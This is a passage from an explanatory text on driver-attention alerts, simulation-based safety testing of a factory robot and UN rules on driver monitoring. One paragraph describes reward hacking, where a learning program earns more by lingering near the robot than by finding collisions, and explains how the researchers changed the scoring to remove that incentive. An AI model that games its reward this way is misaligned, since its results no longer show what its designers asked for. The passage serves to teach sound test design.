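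Designers can also add experience to the driver's state, as they can with trust, and use separate probabilities for drivers who are new to the system and drivers who know it. The rates in the third and fourth weeks of the Tesla study are almost the same. The drivers may have settled into a habit, but Mueller and colleagues say only longer observation could show this.

They suggest starting the alerts earlier, escalating faster and adapting the sequence to how often a driver has triggered it, and note that these ideas need testing. A synthesised controller could adapt the sequence in this way if it stored the number of recent alerts in its setting. Some Pareto-optimal controllers choose randomly between actions, which would make it harder for drivers to learn when the controller will act. Tests with people would also be needed to show whether drivers would then stay more attentive or just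 find the controller more annoying.

### Searching for dangerous behaviour in simulation

A program can search in a simulator for the most dangerous way to walk in front of a moving robot, which would be unsafe to test with volunteers. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, did this for a mobile robot that carries parts through a car factory. They connected the robot's real control software to a simulation and had a learning program steer a virtual worker, who could walk at up to 1.5 m/s and turn at up to 90 degrees per second.

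The program learned by trial and error from a score. A collision earned 100 to 200 points, depending on the speeds of worker and robot. While the robot was moving and the two were not touching, the score was e⁻ᵈ at a distance of d metres, so the program scored more when the two were closer. Huck and colleagues did not blame the robot if the worker walked into it while it stood still or ran into it from behind.

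The tests covered three starting positions and three versions of the robot: one without a laser scanner, and two whose scanners stopped the robot when something came within 1.25 or 2 metres. Each test run had up to 20,000 attempts. The best version of the learning program found more collisions than random movement did in 24 of 27 comparisons. In one case it exploited a gap between the areas covered by the laser scanners.

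The best learning program found only slightly more types of collision than random movement did. Huck and colleagues sorted the collisions into up to nine types, by features such as direction and speed. Of the 78 possible combinations of type and setting across the nine test settings, the best learning program found 62 and random movement found 59. When the robot had the larger scanner and approached from behind, random movement found seven types and the learning program found only five. Using both methods is therefore safer than relying on either alone.

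If the program receives points at every step, it can score more by staying close to the robot than by colliding with it, because a collision ends the attempt. This is an example of what researchers call reward hacking. Each step at half a metre scores 0.61 points. If the simulation took 20 steps per second, walking alongside the robot at that distance for 30 seconds would score 364 points, nearly twice as much as the worst collision. Huck and colleagues avoided this incentive in their best version by awarding only the highest score reached during an attempt, and only at its end.

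The simulation gave the robot the worker's exact position and heading at every step, so the search tested the robot's planning and its scanners but not errors in perception. The search also did not measure how often collisions happen. Even if 20,000 random walks had produced no collision, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.015 per cent on the collision rate only for workers who move at random.

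Field studies can show whether people adopt the behaviour that a search finds in simulation. A program could learn, for instance, that a simulated driver does best by letting go of the wheel as soon as each reminder ends, but it took a month of video to show that some real drivers move towards that behaviour.

### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, sets time limits for monitoring and warning the driver. Under the text adopted in 2020, the car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking, a conscious head movement or use of the controls, have confirmed the driver's presence within the last 30 seconds. Once it does, it must warn the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. The request must intensify within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins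 to stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request began.

In total, 55 seconds may pass between a driver suddenly becoming unconscious and the car beginning to stop. The signs are also much less informative about attention than the attentiveness levels in the driver model, because a person reading a phone blinks and moves their head too. They are suited to detecting a driver who is asleep or has collapsed.

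A separate regulation, No. 171 of 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, in which the driver remains responsible throughout, as with Autopilot. It requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes, escalate its warnings, and stop if the driver remains unresponsive. The car in the Tesla study had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use it for monitoring at the time.

An inspector can check time limits like these with a stopwatch and a tester who sits still. A car can meet all of them even if many drivers ignore its warnings or learn to satisfy them without paying attention. Somebody has to observe drivers over weeks to find out whether they do. FIA Region I's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026) similarly argues that assistance systems will improve safety more if manufacturers develop them around their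 users, and it counts users' trust and acceptance among the key factors.

In 2024, Mueller and colleagues described the official US guidance on how such systems should communicate with drivers as almost a decade out of date. The road safety agency NHTSA was then collecting several years of data on the real-world effects of the safeguards already on sale. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which funded the analysis of the Tesla data, had begun to publish its own ratings of these safeguards to encourage manufacturers to adopt evidence-backed designs.
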